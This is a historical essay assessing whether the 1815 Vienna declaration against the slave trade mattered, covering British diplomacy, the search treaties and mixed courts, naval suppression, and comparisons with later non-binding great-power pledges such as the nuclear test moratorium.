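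Portugal's treaty was a bargain. Castlereagh had been offering money and a new commercial treaty in return for partial abolition. The text of 22 January 1815, in UK Parliament's *Convention between Great Britain and Portugal*, restricted the slave trade and annulled a loan agreement of 1809. It also helped that Britain was asking the Prince Regent of Portugal to act on his own earlier declaration. The preamble, in pdavis.nl's *Treaty concerning the slave trade*, refers to his statement in 1810 that he would work towards gradual abolition.

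### Why the others suspected Britain

Britain had been the largest slave-trading nation until shortly before it began pressing others to end the trade, and many Europeans doubted its motives. Forrest describes French writers who claimed that Britain wanted commercial dominance or men to fight its American wars. History Weblog's *Britain pushes the Congress of Vienna to end slave trade* (2018), an unsigned popular account, adds a more specific suspicion, that Britain's own West Indian islands had plenty of slaves while the islands it was returning had none. If so, a ban would have crippled its competitors' plantations while sparing its own.

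Gladstone's speech in Liverpool suggests that the suspicion of commercial motives had some basis, at least for the merchants. Such motives explain the whole campaign less convincingly, since Forrest finds that commercial arguments played a minor part even in Liverpool. Critics could also point out that British ships and capital were still illegally involved in the slave trade. The abolitionist Zachary Macaulay had listed 36 suspected slave ships leaving Liverpool in 1809 alone.

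Other governments also worried about British naval power. The British navy had been boarding foreign ships off Africa during the war, and Britain wanted to continue in peacetime. Louis XVIII, the restored French king, feared that accepting this would make him look like Britain's subordinate. Prussia and Russia had little or no slave trade to protect, but even they were wary of giving Britain, which had by far the strongest navy, a right it might abuse.

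### The text of 8 February 1815

The French text, in culture.fr's *Déclaration des huit Cours* (2014), opens with the powers' reasons for acting. They stated that people had long regarded the slave trade as immoral, but that the circumstances in which it began and the difficulty of stopping it suddenly had partly hidden how odious it was. This tactful wording made it easier for slave-trading states to sign. The powers added that "the public voice" (*la voix publique*) had now risen in every civilised country to demand that the trade end as soon as possible.

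The declaration of 1815 exaggerated by attributing a largely British demand to the whole of Europe. British petitions had gathered around a million signatures, but opinion in France was much more divided, and Forrest dates the growth of a religious anti-slavery movement there to the 1820s. Campaigners in other countries could later quote the declaration as something their own governments had accepted.

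The preamble also claims that every power with colonies had already recognised "the obligation and the necessity" of abolition in its laws, in treaties or in other formal engagements. This overstated the commitments of Spain and Portugal, which had agreed only to partial limits and a distant end to the trade. The claim could also entrap them in Schimmelfennig's sense, leaving them able to argue only about when to stop.

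The powers then declared "in the face of Europe" that they sincerely wished to help bring about abolition as quickly and effectively as possible, by every means at their disposal. In the next paragraph they took much of this back by leaving the date open, out of regard for the interests, habits and even prejudices of their subjects. They ended by inviting other governments to lend their support.

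Lawyers disagree about whether the declaration was binding. Michel Erpelding, a legal historian, interprets it as setting a binding common goal. Some of the wording supports him, since the text describes the declaration as a reciprocal engagement that the sovereigns had "contracted", and their representatives state that they have authority to make it. Others see only a statement of principle, which fits the powers' talk of wishes and desires and the lack of any date for abolition. An Oxford University Press publication comes close to this second view, finding little more than a duty to negotiate.

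The disagreement would matter most if a state had refused to discuss a date at all, because on Erpelding's reading that would have been a breach of a legal obligation rather than just an embarrassment. Spain and Portugal were more likely to keep talking while their merchants kept trading, which both readings allowed, at least for some years.

### Would Britain have pressed without the petitions?

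Hurst argues in the master's thesis *The Slave Trade Question in European Diplomacy, 1807-1822* (1966) that abolitionist pressure, rather than conviction, led the cabinet to raise the slave trade at European conferences. Oxford University Press claims only that the campaign of 1814 "helped to force the hand" of British diplomacy.

The order of events supports the modest claim. The petitions cannot have caused the Commons motion of 2 May, the treaty with Denmark or France's promise to support universal abolition, because all three came first. Britain had also arranged for French help at the congress before Clarkson sent his circular, so it would almost certainly have raised abolition at Vienna without the petitions.

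The petitions made failure more damaging for ministers. Castlereagh described the proposals to France and Spain as an "indispensable duty, under the circumstances in which we have been placed", which suggests he would have offered less if he had been free to choose. Parliament also kept up the pressure. Hansard records one member asking whether a treaty with Spain limited the slave trade, and complaining that Britain would never have a better opportunity to obtain such limits.

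Public pressure may also explain why the result was a public declaration. Castlereagh had to show the petitioners what he had achieved, and a secret understanding with Talleyrand would have been useless for that. The declaration served this purpose fairly well. Many abolitionists were disappointed, but Wilberforce wrote privately after meeting Castlereagh that he believed "all done that could be done".

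None of this shows what would have happened without the abolitionist movement as a whole. Abolitionists had been lobbying Parliament for about two decades when the government made its promises there in 1806 and 1810, so Hurst may be right about the movement even though the petitions of 1814 came too late to start the policy.

### Would the others have signed without British leverage?

Austria, Prussia and Russia had no slave trade of their own, so signing required them to give up almost nothing. But they also had little reason to propose a declaration, and without Britain there would probably have been none.

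It is harder to say how much British leverage influenced the three slave-trading powers. It seems to have worked on Portugal, which accepted a geographical limit as part of a bargain. It failed with France, which would not abolish the trade immediately even in return for a colony. Yet France signed the declaration, which condemned the trade but set no date for abolition, and this fits the view that declarations are mere talk.

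But Talleyrand was careful about the wording of France's commitments. When Britain wanted a treaty clause promising immediate abolition north of the equator, he had it reworded so that Louis would consent only once he was sure his colonies' needs allowed it. "We ceded nothing and nevertheless the English are content with us," he told the king. His care suggests he thought someone might later hold France to what it had signed.

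Much of this evidence comes from the British side. Castlereagh's letters are good evidence of what Britain offered and when, and of what he wanted Liverpool to believe, but weaker evidence of why the French, Spanish and Portuguese agreed to anything. Webster's selection adds a further bias. He and his assistants consulted perhaps 50,000 or 60,000 documents, but he left out most Spanish affairs and most of the detail on questions he considered subordinate. The unpublished files contain more. For example, King's Collections' *The Congress of Vienna* reproduces a Foreign Office register from January 1815 that lists ministers' correspondence about the slave trade. But even a complete archive could not show how Talleyrand would have responded if Britain had offered nothing.

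### Napoleon's decree

In March 1815, Napoleon returned from exile on Elba and took power in Paris. The congress was still sitting and was trying to remove him when he abolished the French slave trade by decree on 29 March. The decree banned new slaving expeditions from France and its colonies, but let ships that had already sailed finish their voyages and sell the people on board. Louis XVIII's government had refused to abolish the trade immediately, even in exchange for a colony.

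Oxford University Press explains Napoleon's decree as an attempt to placate the powers at Vienna. Forrest calls it a political manoeuvre by which Napoleon hoped to present himself to the French as a man of the people in the tradition of the Revolution. Neither suggests that he had become an abolitionist. He had restored slavery in Guadeloupe and Guiana, and he did little to enforce the decree. Within a week, a slave ship from Nantes was on its way to West Africa.

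Napoleon could have had both audiences in mind. The declaration could have influenced him only under the first explanation, and even then it may have been unnecessary, because he could have learned from the petitions what Britain wanted. So although the decree followed the declaration by seven weeks, the timing is weak evidence that the declaration led to it.

The decree put Louis in an awkward position. If he returned to the throne and repealed it, he would reopen a slave trade that Napoleon had closed. On 5 June Wilberforce asked in the Commons what Britain had arranged with Louis, and Hansard records Castlereagh's reply that the situation was now "most favourable".

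Napoleon lost at Waterloo on 18 June. IALS's *Protocol on the abolition of the slave trade by France* records that Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia met on 26 July to discuss French abolition. In the peace negotiations that followed, Britain obtained a commitment from France to end the trade. Months of diplomacy at Vienna had failed to achieve this, and military defeat probably did more to bring it about than the declaration did. Spain and Portugal had suffered no such defeat. To deal with them and the other remaining traders, Castlereagh turned to the ambassadors' conferences in London that de Graaf, de Haan and Vick (2019) describe, and to separate treaties that set up courts and allowed naval patrols.

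## What happened to the slave trade after 1815

For 35 years after the declaration, the Atlantic slave trade hardly shrank. SlaveVoyages' *Trans-Atlantic Slave Trade*, a database that historians compiled from the records of individual voyages, gives these estimates of the number of captives who left Africa:

| Carrier | 1776–1800 | 1801–1825 | 1826–1850 | 1851–1866 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 748,612 | 283,959 | 0 | 0 |
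| Portugal and Brazil | 673,167 | 1,160,601 | 1,299,969 | 9,309 |
| France | 433,061 | 135,815 | 68,074 | 0 |
| United States | 67,443 | 109,545 | 1,850 | 476 |
| Netherlands | 40,773 | 2,669 | 357 | 0 |
| Denmark and Baltic | 39,199 | 16,316 | 0 | 0 |
| Spain and Uruguay | 6,415 | 168,087 | 400,728 | 215,824 |
| All | 2,008,670 | 1,876,992 | 1,770,978 | 225,609 |

The main change before 1850 was in who carried the captives. Spanish, Portuguese and Brazilian slavers carried about a third of them in the last quarter of the eighteenth century and 96 per cent in the second quarter of the nineteenth. Spain and Portugal were the two powers that had insisted at Vienna on eight more years of trading. Britain withdrew from the trade because of its own ban of 1807.

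The total for 1801 to 1825 cannot show what happened in 1815, because it covers fourteen years before the declaration and ten after it. Figures for shorter periods are rougher. *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999) gives 771,000 captives imported in the 1790s and an average of 525,000 shipped per decade from 1811 to 1850. Jenny Martinez's essay in Boston Review puts arrivals between 1800 and 1810 at more than half a million. If these older and lower estimates are roughly comparable, most of the fall came before the declaration.

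The trade might have grown faster without the declaration, since peace had reopened sea routes and world demand for sugar was rising. The figures rule out a large and lasting reduction, but not a small one.

The estimates also have gaps. *Research Note on Captive Atlantic Flows* (Manning and Liu, 2020) draws on 33,345 known voyages, but only 5,125 have a record of both how many people embarked and how many landed, so researchers have to infer the missing numbers. It estimates 10.8 million embarkations between 1650 and 1870, compared with 9.7 million in *Estimates of the Size and Direction of Transatlantic Slave Trade* (Eltis and Lachance, 2010). An earlier work by Eltis, *The Volume and Structure of the Transatlantic Slave Trade*, put the figure for 1801–1825 at about 1.65 million, some 12 per cent below the current one. These differences are too small to alter the general pattern.

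The figures by carrier are less reliable, because slavers changed flags to avoid capture. According to Boston Review, the ships still trading to Cuba in the 1860s sailed mostly under the American flag. In the database, however, American carriers account for only 476 captives after 1850, and Spanish carriers for more than 215,000. Many Spanish ventures probably sailed under the American flag.

### Why a British court ruled for a French slaver

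In 1808 a British warship used its wartime right of search to stop the *Amedie*, which was flying the American flag, and found captives on board. The appeal court accepted that the law of nations did not prohibit the slave trade, but held that the trade was so contrary to natural justice that judges should presume it illegal unless the owners' own country allowed it. The United States had banned the trade, so the owners had no claim. British courts used this reasoning to condemn dozens of American, French, Spanish and Portuguese slave ships before 1815.

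Once the war was over, a warship could stop a foreign merchant vessel only on suspicion of piracy, and the law of nations did not treat slave trading as piracy. Naval officers went on seizing slavers anyway. A lower court condemned one captured French ship, *Le Louis*, for slave trading and for forcibly resisting search. Sir William Scott reversed that sentence in the High Court of Admiralty in London on 15 December 1817. He held that no British statute could affect the rights of foreigners if it was inconsistent with the law of nations.

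By then, France had joined Britain at Vienna in condemning the slave trade and had promised to end it. Neither the condemnation nor the promise gave a British captain the right to board a French ship. Even if French law had clearly banned the voyage, enforcement would have been up to France under Scott's reasoning, because Britain needed a treaty that expressly allowed the search.

The two cases together show that a condemnation could matter in court when the navy already had a lawful reason to be aboard, as in the *Amedie* case, where the principle helped to decide who kept the ship. The principle was no help in peacetime, because the navy had no such reason to board.

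### Treaties that allowed the navy to search

Britain had already begun to negotiate for permission to search foreign ships. It signed a convention with Portugal in July 1817, a treaty with Spain that September, and an agreement with the Netherlands in May 1818. Securing Europe, Fighting its Enemies, a European research project on nineteenth-century security, credits the *Le Louis* judgment with strengthening abolition efforts. Officials stopped linking slave trading to piracy and relied on detailed agreements about search and seizure instead of a universal ban. But Britain had signed two of the three agreements before the judgment, so the judgment confirmed the policy more than it started it.

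In an 1817 treaty with Britain, Spain banned its slave trade north of the equator and agreed to end all of it by 30 May 1820, almost three years sooner than the date it had insisted on at Vienna in 1815. According to Boston Review, Britain obtained such treaties through a mixture of threats, cash payments and moral persuasion. Their effects are hard to separate, and the cash alone may explain why Spain conceded more.

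Under the treaties, each navy could stop the other country's merchant ships and take suspected slavers before a "mixed commission", a court with a judge from each state. The procedure worked like this:

1. The capturing warship took the vessel to a court, usually the one at Freetown in Sierra Leone.
2. The two judges decided whether the ship had been trading illegally. If they disagreed, they drew lots to choose an arbitrator from one of the two countries, who cast the deciding vote.
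3. If the court condemned the ship, it freed the captives and auctioned the vessel. The two governments and the crew of the capturing ship shared the proceeds.
4. The slaver's crew could face a criminal trial, but only in their own country.

These courts had power over ships but could not punish a government that broke the treaty. They were still more than a forum for complaints, because they sat permanently and could rule on captures made after the states signed. Boston Review describes them as the first permanent international courts, a century before the League of Nations set up its own.

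The mixed courts heard more than 600 cases and freed almost 80,000 people, some of whom then became "apprentices" in Cuba or Brazil under conditions close to slavery. The courts in Freetown handled over 500 of the cases. In the busiest years, as many as one in five or six ships in the transatlantic trade came before a mixed court. But Britain made nearly all the captures, and other governments left their judges' seats empty for long periods.

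### Shackles as evidence

The first treaties let the navy seize a ship only if it had captives on board. A slaver waiting off the African coast with an empty hold was safe, even if its purpose was obvious. To avoid seizure, a captain who saw a warship approaching could land his captives quickly or, in some cases, murder them by throwing them overboard.

Britain spent years negotiating amendments. A first set, agreed with Spain and the Netherlands in 1822, extended the rule to ships that had carried captives earlier in the voyage. The more important change was the "equipment clause", which the Netherlands accepted in 1823, France in 1833 and Spain in 1835. It listed equipment that a slaver needed and an ordinary merchant ship usually did not, such as shackles, planks for an extra deck, or far more water casks than the crew could use. A single item was typically enough to justify seizure.

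The list gave inspectors something to check in place of an act they might never catch in progress. It also let the navy intervene before traders had put anyone on board. In the earlier calculation, an equipment clause raises *q*, the chance that others will notice a breach, without changing what a government has promised.

But a ship could still escape by flying the flag of a state that had not agreed to let its ships be searched, and two of the largest maritime powers had not joined the 1817 system.

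### France, the United States and the treaty of 1841

France never joined the mixed courts. In an 1831 convention it accepted mutual search, but only in part of the Atlantic, and only French judges could try French ships. In December 1841 Britain, France, Austria, Prussia and Russia signed a treaty that extended the right of search across the Atlantic and Indian oceans and included an equipment clause. On paper, this was the closest the European powers had come to enforcing the principle they had announced at Vienna.

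The United States objected, although it was not being asked to sign. Lewis Cass, the American minister in Paris, protested to the French government in February 1842 that the treaty might lead Britain to claim a right to search American ships as well. American governments had been sensitive about this since before the War of 1812, and Britain and the United States had had a war scare in 1841.

France then refused to ratify the treaty it had signed. French newspapers accused Britain of using the campaign against the slave trade as cover for controlling the seas, and the public was angry about the boarding of French merchant ships under the earlier convention. In 1845 Britain had to give up mutual search with France in return for a French squadron off West Africa. The United States had made a similar arrangement in 1842, when it promised to keep its own ships on the coast but would not let the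 British navy search vessels under its flag.

Neither government withdrew its condemnation of the slave trade. They objected to foreign inspection, a position that could be sincere but was also very convenient for slavers. Kaufmann and Pape observe that the American government took almost no steps against the use of its flag in the trade until 1862. The principle was the same that year as in 1842, but the slave states' rebellion had changed the politics in Washington, and Lincoln's administration accepted both mutual search and mixed courts.

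### Portugal and Brazil

Britain was less patient with weaker states. When Portugal would not agree to a new treaty, Parliament passed an act in 1839 that authorised the navy to seize Portuguese slave ships and British courts to condemn them. The Critic's *The Royal Navy in the front line against slavery* notes that the act was partly meant to stop slavers on the Brazilian route from using Portugal's flag for protection. The act relied on a strained interpretation of the existing treaties. Portugal protested, and war seemed possible, but in 1842 it signed a new treaty with fewer loopholes. The slave trade under the Portuguese flag then dropped sharply.

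Brazil promised in an 1826 treaty to outlaw the import of slaves, and passed its own law against it in 1831. Richards records in *Jurisdiction and Afro-Brazilian Legal Politics from Colonialism to Early Independence* that slave traders kept trafficking many Africans to Brazil in breach of both. Local officials often ignored the landings.

In 1845 Brazil declared that the treaty had lapsed and closed the mixed court in Rio de Janeiro. Parliament replied with the Aberdeen Act, which let British courts try Brazilian slavers. Britain justified this with a clause in which Brazil had agreed to treat the slave trade as piracy. By 1850 the British navy was seizing ships inside Brazilian waters, and it exchanged fire with a Brazilian fort. Brazil passed a new law against the trade that year, and this time officials enforced it. By 1853 imports of enslaved people were close to zero.

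In Boston Review's account, British force was the catalyst, but Brazilian politicians also disliked being outside an order that other states had joined. One leader told the legislature that Brazil was now the only nation that had not accepted the system, and asked, "Can we resist the torrent? I think not." This might be evidence that a norm had spread, or he might have been justifying a surrender to Britain without mentioning its gunboats.

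### How much the patrols achieved

*The long campaign: Britain's fight to end the slave trade*, by the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan, uses new archival data to examine how the navy's patrols grew, how much they reduced the trade, and why Parliament kept funding them. According to the economist Alex Tabarrok's summary in the Marginal Revolution post *The British War on Slavery* (2025), the patrols were small at first and peaked in the late 1840s and early 1850s, when they occupied over 14 per cent of the fleet. The Boston Review essay gives a higher share, between a sixth and a quarter of the navy's ships in the 1830s and 1840s. In all, the patrols captured some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people.

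Gwee and Tan nevertheless conclude that the patrols reduced the slave trade modestly at best. The large reduction came with Brazil's law of 1850. By mid-century, nearly 80 per cent of transatlantic slaving voyages sailed under Brazilian or Portuguese flags, so closing the Brazilian market removed most of the trade.

The number of people freed is a poor guide to the navy's effect on the slave trade. The Maritime Executive's *Enforcing the Rule of Law* reports that between 1808 and 1863, 150,000 to 200,000 people were rescued and an estimated 3.2 million were shipped, a ratio of roughly one to twenty. The true effect could be larger, since the risk of capture raised insurance costs and must have discouraged some voyages. It could also be smaller, because if planters ordered replacements for every captured shipload, traders would have enslaved another person for each one the navy freed.

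Suppression may also have made some crossings worse. Manning and Liu estimate that a typical ship from West Central Africa to the Caribbean carried 352 captives before 1850 and 686 in the 1850s and 1860s, and that the share who died on the way rose from 11 to 19 per cent. The later figures are based on only about two dozen well-documented voyages, but they are consistent with traders using fewer, fuller ships once the business had become risky.

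Cuba is a useful comparison with Brazil because British patrols pursued slave ships bound for both. In the database, Portuguese and Brazilian carriers embarked about 52,000 captives a year in 1826–1850 but fewer than 600 a year in 1851–1866. Spanish carriers, who mostly supplied Cuba, embarked about 16,000 a year in the first period and still embarked 13,500 a year in the second. Cuban officials still tolerated the trade, and Spain did not end it until 1867, according to SlaveVoyages' *Glossary*. The comparison is imperfect because carriers and destinations do not match exactly and some traders may have moved from Brazil to Cuba. But the difference is so large that enforcement in the importing country probably mattered far more than patrols at sea.

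### What it cost Britain, and why Britain paid

Kaufmann and Pape studied Britain's campaign because it was the most expensive case they could find of a state acting for a moral purpose abroad. They counted only actions that a government justified on moral grounds and that left its own citizens worse off on balance. They then examined whether theories that stress power, international institutions, or the spread of ideas could explain the case.

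They estimate that the campaign cost Britain 1.78 per cent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867, as well as about 5,000 lives, mostly through disease. The total needs some unpacking:

| Source of loss | Share of national income a year |
|---|---|
| Diplomatic, legal and naval costs of suppression | 0.05% |
| Compensation to planters for emancipation | 0.09% |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
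| Lost slave trade, including supplies to traders | 0.55% |
| Lost exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Lost exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Lost sugar-carrying trade | 0.23% |
| Higher sugar prices for British consumers | 0.24% |

These items add up to 1.95 per cent, not 1.78. The difference equals the item for exports to West Africa, which Kaufmann and Pape may have already counted under supplies to slave traders. The total also depends on how the British economy would have developed if Britain had kept both the slave trade and slavery, which is very hard to estimate.

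More importantly, suppressing other countries' trade accounts for only 0.05 percentage points, less than 3 per cent of the total. The rest is nearly all what Britain lost by leaving the slave trade and later freeing its own slaves. As a share of income, policing others cost Britain only about a fifth of what rich countries gave in untied development aid between 1975 and 1996. The table leaves out diplomatic damage, which Kaufmann and Pape would add. The quarrel with France over searches helped keep relations poor for several years, and they argue that it pushed Britain towards an alliance with Russia it would have preferred to avoid.

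Kaufmann and Pape judge that none of the three families of theory fits well. Britain gained neither wealth nor power from the campaign. International institutions did not help the campaign, since the law of the sea protected the slavers. Ideas mattered, but Kaufmann and Pape find that campaigners abroad had almost no influence on British policy. The movement's core was among Protestant Dissenters, who worshipped outside the established Church. They saw slavery as part of a corruption that endangered the souls of the English, and wanted to reform their own society first.

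The Dissenters were never close to a majority, but they got what they wanted because the main parties were often evenly matched and needed their support. In 1807 the ruling aristocracy saw abolition as a way to repair its reputation, and in 1832 Dissenters and their allies helped the Whigs win. By the 1840s national prestige and inertia may also have kept the patrols going.

Gwee and Tan studied a related question using parliamentary votes on whether to end the patrols. They found that principled opposition to the slave trade was the dominant factor in support for the patrols. The Member of Parliament William Hutt led the main attempt to withdraw the ships, and the Commons defeated his motion in 1850. One study emphasises principle and the other party arithmetic, but they are compatible, because a minority needs commitment to keep supporting the patrols and can win only if others need its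 votes.

Both studies weaken the claim that the declaration mattered much to British policy. If domestic politics drove the campaign, Britain would probably have pursued it after 1815 even without the declaration. Kaufmann and Pape even suggest that the lack of help from other countries strengthened British resolve, because people came to see persistence as a matter of national honour.

British policy was inconsistent, however. In 1814 Castlereagh had threatened a boycott of slave-trading states' colonial produce, but in 1846 Parliament equalised the duties on sugar so that slave-grown sugar from Cuba and Brazil could compete in Britain. Protecting sugar grown by free labour had been costing British consumers at least £5 million a year. For the next few years, Britain bought more from the plantations while still pursuing the slave ships that supplied them.

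### Declaration, British power or laws in the importing countries

A case for the declaration's influence would begin with the treaties that followed it. The declaration left the date of abolition to negotiation, and Spain and Portugal negotiated within three years. They had already conceded the principle in public, so Britain had only to press them on timing and inspection. The treaties then gave Britain its legal arguments against Portugal in 1839 and Brazil in 1845. On this view, the Brazilian law of 1850 can be traced back to the declaration of 1815.

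The weakest step in this argument is the first, from the Vienna declaration to the treaties of 1817. Britain had already made a treaty with Portugal before the powers signed the declaration, and its money, its navy and public pressure at home would probably have produced something like the 1817 treaties anyway. The declaration may have made them somewhat easier to get, but nothing in the shipping record or the later treaties shows by how much. Brazil is no better as evidence that a non-binding declaration had an effect, because the promises Britain held it to were treaty obligations.

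The case that British power ended the trade is stronger. Kaufmann and Pape attribute about 80 per cent of the eventual suppression to direct British efforts, and Portugal and Brazil both gave way soon after Britain began seizing their ships. But the 80 per cent figure credits British coercion for the Brazilian and Cuban decisions, which is part of what is in dispute. British power also had clear limits, since France and the United States refused for decades to let Britain search their ships.

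Laws against importing slaves were the most immediate cause of the end of the trade when officials enforced them. Brazil, for example, banned the trade in 1831 with little result and again in 1850 with great success. An obvious difference in 1850 was the presence of British warships in Brazilian harbours. Opinion inside Brazil had also shifted, and *British Empire and the Suppression of the Slave Trade to Brazil* connects the end of the trade with wider changes in the world economy.

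The most plausible account combines the last two explanations. Brazilian enforcement closed the market, and British coercion did much to bring about that enforcement. The declaration probably contributed a little, as an early public admission that the slave trade needed an end date. It is hard to credit it with abolition, because nearly 1.8 million more people were put on slave ships to cross the Atlantic between 1826 and 1850.

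### Did suppression serve empire?

Critics of the campaign argue that it gave Britain a moral reason to expand its power. The navy searched other countries' ships, attacked slave depots on the African coast and captured Lagos in 1851. Britain annexed the town ten years later. British officials also made treaties with African rulers who often had little choice. The historian Robert Tombs, who defends the campaign, accepts that action against slavery sometimes led to imperial rule.

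His reply is that slavery would have continued openly and on a vast scale if Britain had not changed its mind. Kaufmann and Pape answer the charge about motives more directly, pointing out that Britain's West African bases were thousands of miles from the valuable sea routes and had almost no use except against slavers. Lagos, in 1861, was the first acquisition with much economic promise. The bases became useful in the 1880s, when European states were dividing up Africa, but nobody could have planned for that in 1807. The historian Howard Temperley, quoted on the Victorian Web, thought that expanding the slave trade would have served British interests best.

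These replies are convincing about why the campaign began, but a policy that starts for moral reasons can still serve conquest later. The Brussels Conference Act of 1890 is the best evidence for the critics. Seventeen states signed it, including the European colonial powers, the United States, the Ottoman Empire and Zanzibar. The Atlantic trade had been over for more than twenty years, so the act dealt with the traffic inside Africa and across the Indian Ocean. Unlike the declaration, it was a binding treaty with practical duties, including the exchange of information and a limited right to search small vessels in part of the Indian Ocean. France still refused to accept the articles on search. The act's first article listed ways to fight the slave trade in the African interior, starting with the extension of colonial administration, including its courts and soldiers.

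## Later declarations compared: which ones great powers kept

Britain backed the 1815 declaration with money, threats and warships, which makes it hard to tell what the promise achieved by itself. Six commitments governments have made since 1945 had less force behind them. Some are resolutions of the UN General Assembly, and others are parallel announcements in which each government stated its own policy and invited its rivals to match it. None was legally binding at the start. They differ in who pressed for them, what states were expected to do, what the great powers had to give up, and how easily others could see a breach.

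### Human rights

At the San Francisco conference that founded the UN in 1945, Latin American governments and American civic groups pressed for stronger language on human rights than the great powers had planned. The General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration on 10 December 1948 by 48 votes to none. The Soviet Union, five other communist members, Saudi Arabia and South Africa abstained.

The declaration's thirty articles cover fair trials, free expression, equal treatment and freedom from torture, among other things. Living up to them would have required major changes from the great powers. Soviet labour camps held about two and a half million people in the early 1950s, many American states enforced racial segregation by law, and Britain and France ruled colonies whose people could not vote them out. Voting for the text required much less, because its drafters presented it as "a common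 standard of achievement", a phrase that Shelton quotes. Some breaches, such as segregated schools, were plain to see, while others happened in places that no outsider could visit.

The UN meant to follow up quickly with a treaty, but this took almost two decades, according to *International Human Rights and the International Human Rights System*, Asia Pacific Forum's manual for national human rights bodies. In December 1966 the Assembly adopted two covenants, one on civil and political rights and one on economic, social and cultural rights, and both came into force in 1976. The United States and China have each ratified only the covenant that requires less of their own political system. The United States ratified the first in 1992, and China ratified the second in 2001. China has also signed the first but not ratified it.

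The manual describes the 1948 declaration as only a statement of aspirations at the time, but considers that much of it, if not all, has since become customary law because states endorsed it so often. Its influence on legal texts is therefore very strong, but its influence on the great powers' conduct is much harder to find. The Soviet camps shrank after Stalin died in 1953, and a domestic movement and the courts ended American segregation. The declaration may have helped in the American case, but neither change followed it closely enough to show that it had an effect.

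### The nuclear test moratorium

Fear of fallout drove the campaign against nuclear testing. It grew after March 1954, when the largest American test contaminated inhabited Pacific islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. By early 1958 more than 9,000 scientists had signed the chemist Linus Pauling's petition to end tests. The Soviet Union announced a halt that March, having just finished a series of tests. The United States and Britain finished their own series and stopped at the end of October. The Soviet Union carried out two more tests in early November, after which all three countries refrained from testing, although they had signed no agreement.

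Stopping nuclear tests was a sacrifice for the great powers, because military planners did not trust untested warhead designs. If a country had broken its pledge with a test in the atmosphere, others could have detected the blast and the fallout. Small underground tests were much harder to tell from earthquakes.

The moratorium lasted 34 months. President Eisenhower announced in December 1959 that the United States considered itself free to resume testing, though it would give notice first. France, which had made no such pledge, tested its first bomb in February 1960. On 30 August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, and exploded a bomb two days later. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks. On 30 October the Soviet Union set off the largest bomb ever tested, at about 50 megatons.

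By the usual tallies, the United States and the Soviet Union carried out about 110 nuclear tests in 1958, none in 1959 or 1960, and about 175 in 1962. Much of the testing seems to have moved to the years on either side of the pause. From 1958 to 1962 the two countries averaged around 70 tests a year, compared with about 50 in 1957.

In August 1963 the three powers signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on the inspections needed to detect them.

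Later moratoriums have lasted longer. The United States stopped explosive testing in 1992, and Russia says it also observes a moratorium. But a 2020 US government report accused Russia of experiments that had produced a nuclear yield (The Washington Times, 2020). Such experiments are too small for outsiders to detect reliably. In November 2023, Russia withdrew its ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which had never come into force (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*). The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) carried a warning that renewed American testing would lead other nuclear powers to test too.

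### Nuclear weapons in orbit

Few people campaigned against putting nuclear weapons into orbit. Mexico proposed a ban in 1963, and an understanding between the United States and the Soviet Union made it possible. On 17 October 1963 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution by acclamation calling on states not to place nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit around the Earth or station them elsewhere in space. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 made this legally binding in very similar words.

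The superpowers gave up little by forgoing bombs in orbit. Such a bomb passes over its target only at certain times and is harder to control than a missile in a silo. The United States had already said in 1962 that it had no programme to build one. Both countries also had satellites that a nuclear explosion in space could damage. An American nuclear test in space in July 1962 had damaged several satellites, including Britain's first.

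Other states can track satellites but cannot easily tell what is inside them. The United States accepted the 1963 resolution without inspections because officials thought their own tracking was good enough. From the late 1960s, the Soviet Union came close to breaking the treaty by testing and deploying a missile that could send a warhead into orbit and bring it down before it had circled the Earth once. American officials decided that this was not a violation.

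No state is publicly known to have put a nuclear weapon in orbit in the six decades since, but the ban now looks less secure. In April 2024 Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution reaffirming it. The next month a Pentagon official told Congress of concern that Russia was developing the ability to "fly a nuclear weapon in space", which could disable many satellites at once. Deploying such a weapon would violate the treaty. Kristensen and colleagues note that a Russian satellite believed to be connected with the project seemed to be spinning out of control in April 2025.

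### The nuclear withdrawals of 1991 and 1992

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would bring home and destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons. It would also stop carrying tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use on or near a battlefield, on surface ships and attack submarines in normal circumstances. No mass campaign had demanded these cuts. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance*, Bush feared that the Kremlin might lose control of its arsenal as the Soviet Union broke up, and hoped that Moscow would follow his example.

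The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, responded eight days later by promising to eliminate all nuclear artillery shells, nuclear mines and warheads for tactical missiles, and to move naval weapons into central storage. In January 1992 Boris Yeltsin confirmed these promises for Russia and added more, including the destruction of a third of its sea-based tactical weapons and half of its airborne ones.

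The United States gave up little by keeping the pledges, since many of the weapons had lost their purpose when the Eastern bloc broke up. The pledges did not cover the nuclear bombs that its aircraft could deliver from bases in Europe, and it kept those. Bush (1992), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, declared all the planned withdrawals complete, and the United States had finished destroying the weapons by 2003. In 1991 it had nearly 5,000 tactical weapons deployed overseas, and by the mid-1990s its entire tactical stockpile had fallen below 1,000.

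Russia's record is harder to judge. Corin's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* classes the pledges as politically rather than legally binding, and as impossible to verify. *Tactical Nuclear Weapons*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), explains part of the difficulty: the two sides never agreed on any data, and declared only the proportions that they would eliminate or store. Those proportions can't be converted into numbers of weapons without a reliable starting total, and estimates of the Soviet tactical arsenal in 1991 ran from 12,000 to nearly 21,700.

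In 2007 a Russian general claimed that Russia had cut its nuclear weapons by 50 per cent in the air force, 60 per cent in missile defence and 30 per cent on nuclear submarines. These cuts are close to what Yeltsin had promised, but nobody outside Russia could confirm them. For the ground forces, the general mentioned only a commitment to remove the weapons completely. The Washington Times reported that the US government concluded in 2020 that Russia no longer felt bound by that part of the pledge. American officials still list nuclear mines and warheads for ground-launched missiles among Russia's weapons, though Gorbachev had promised to eliminate both.

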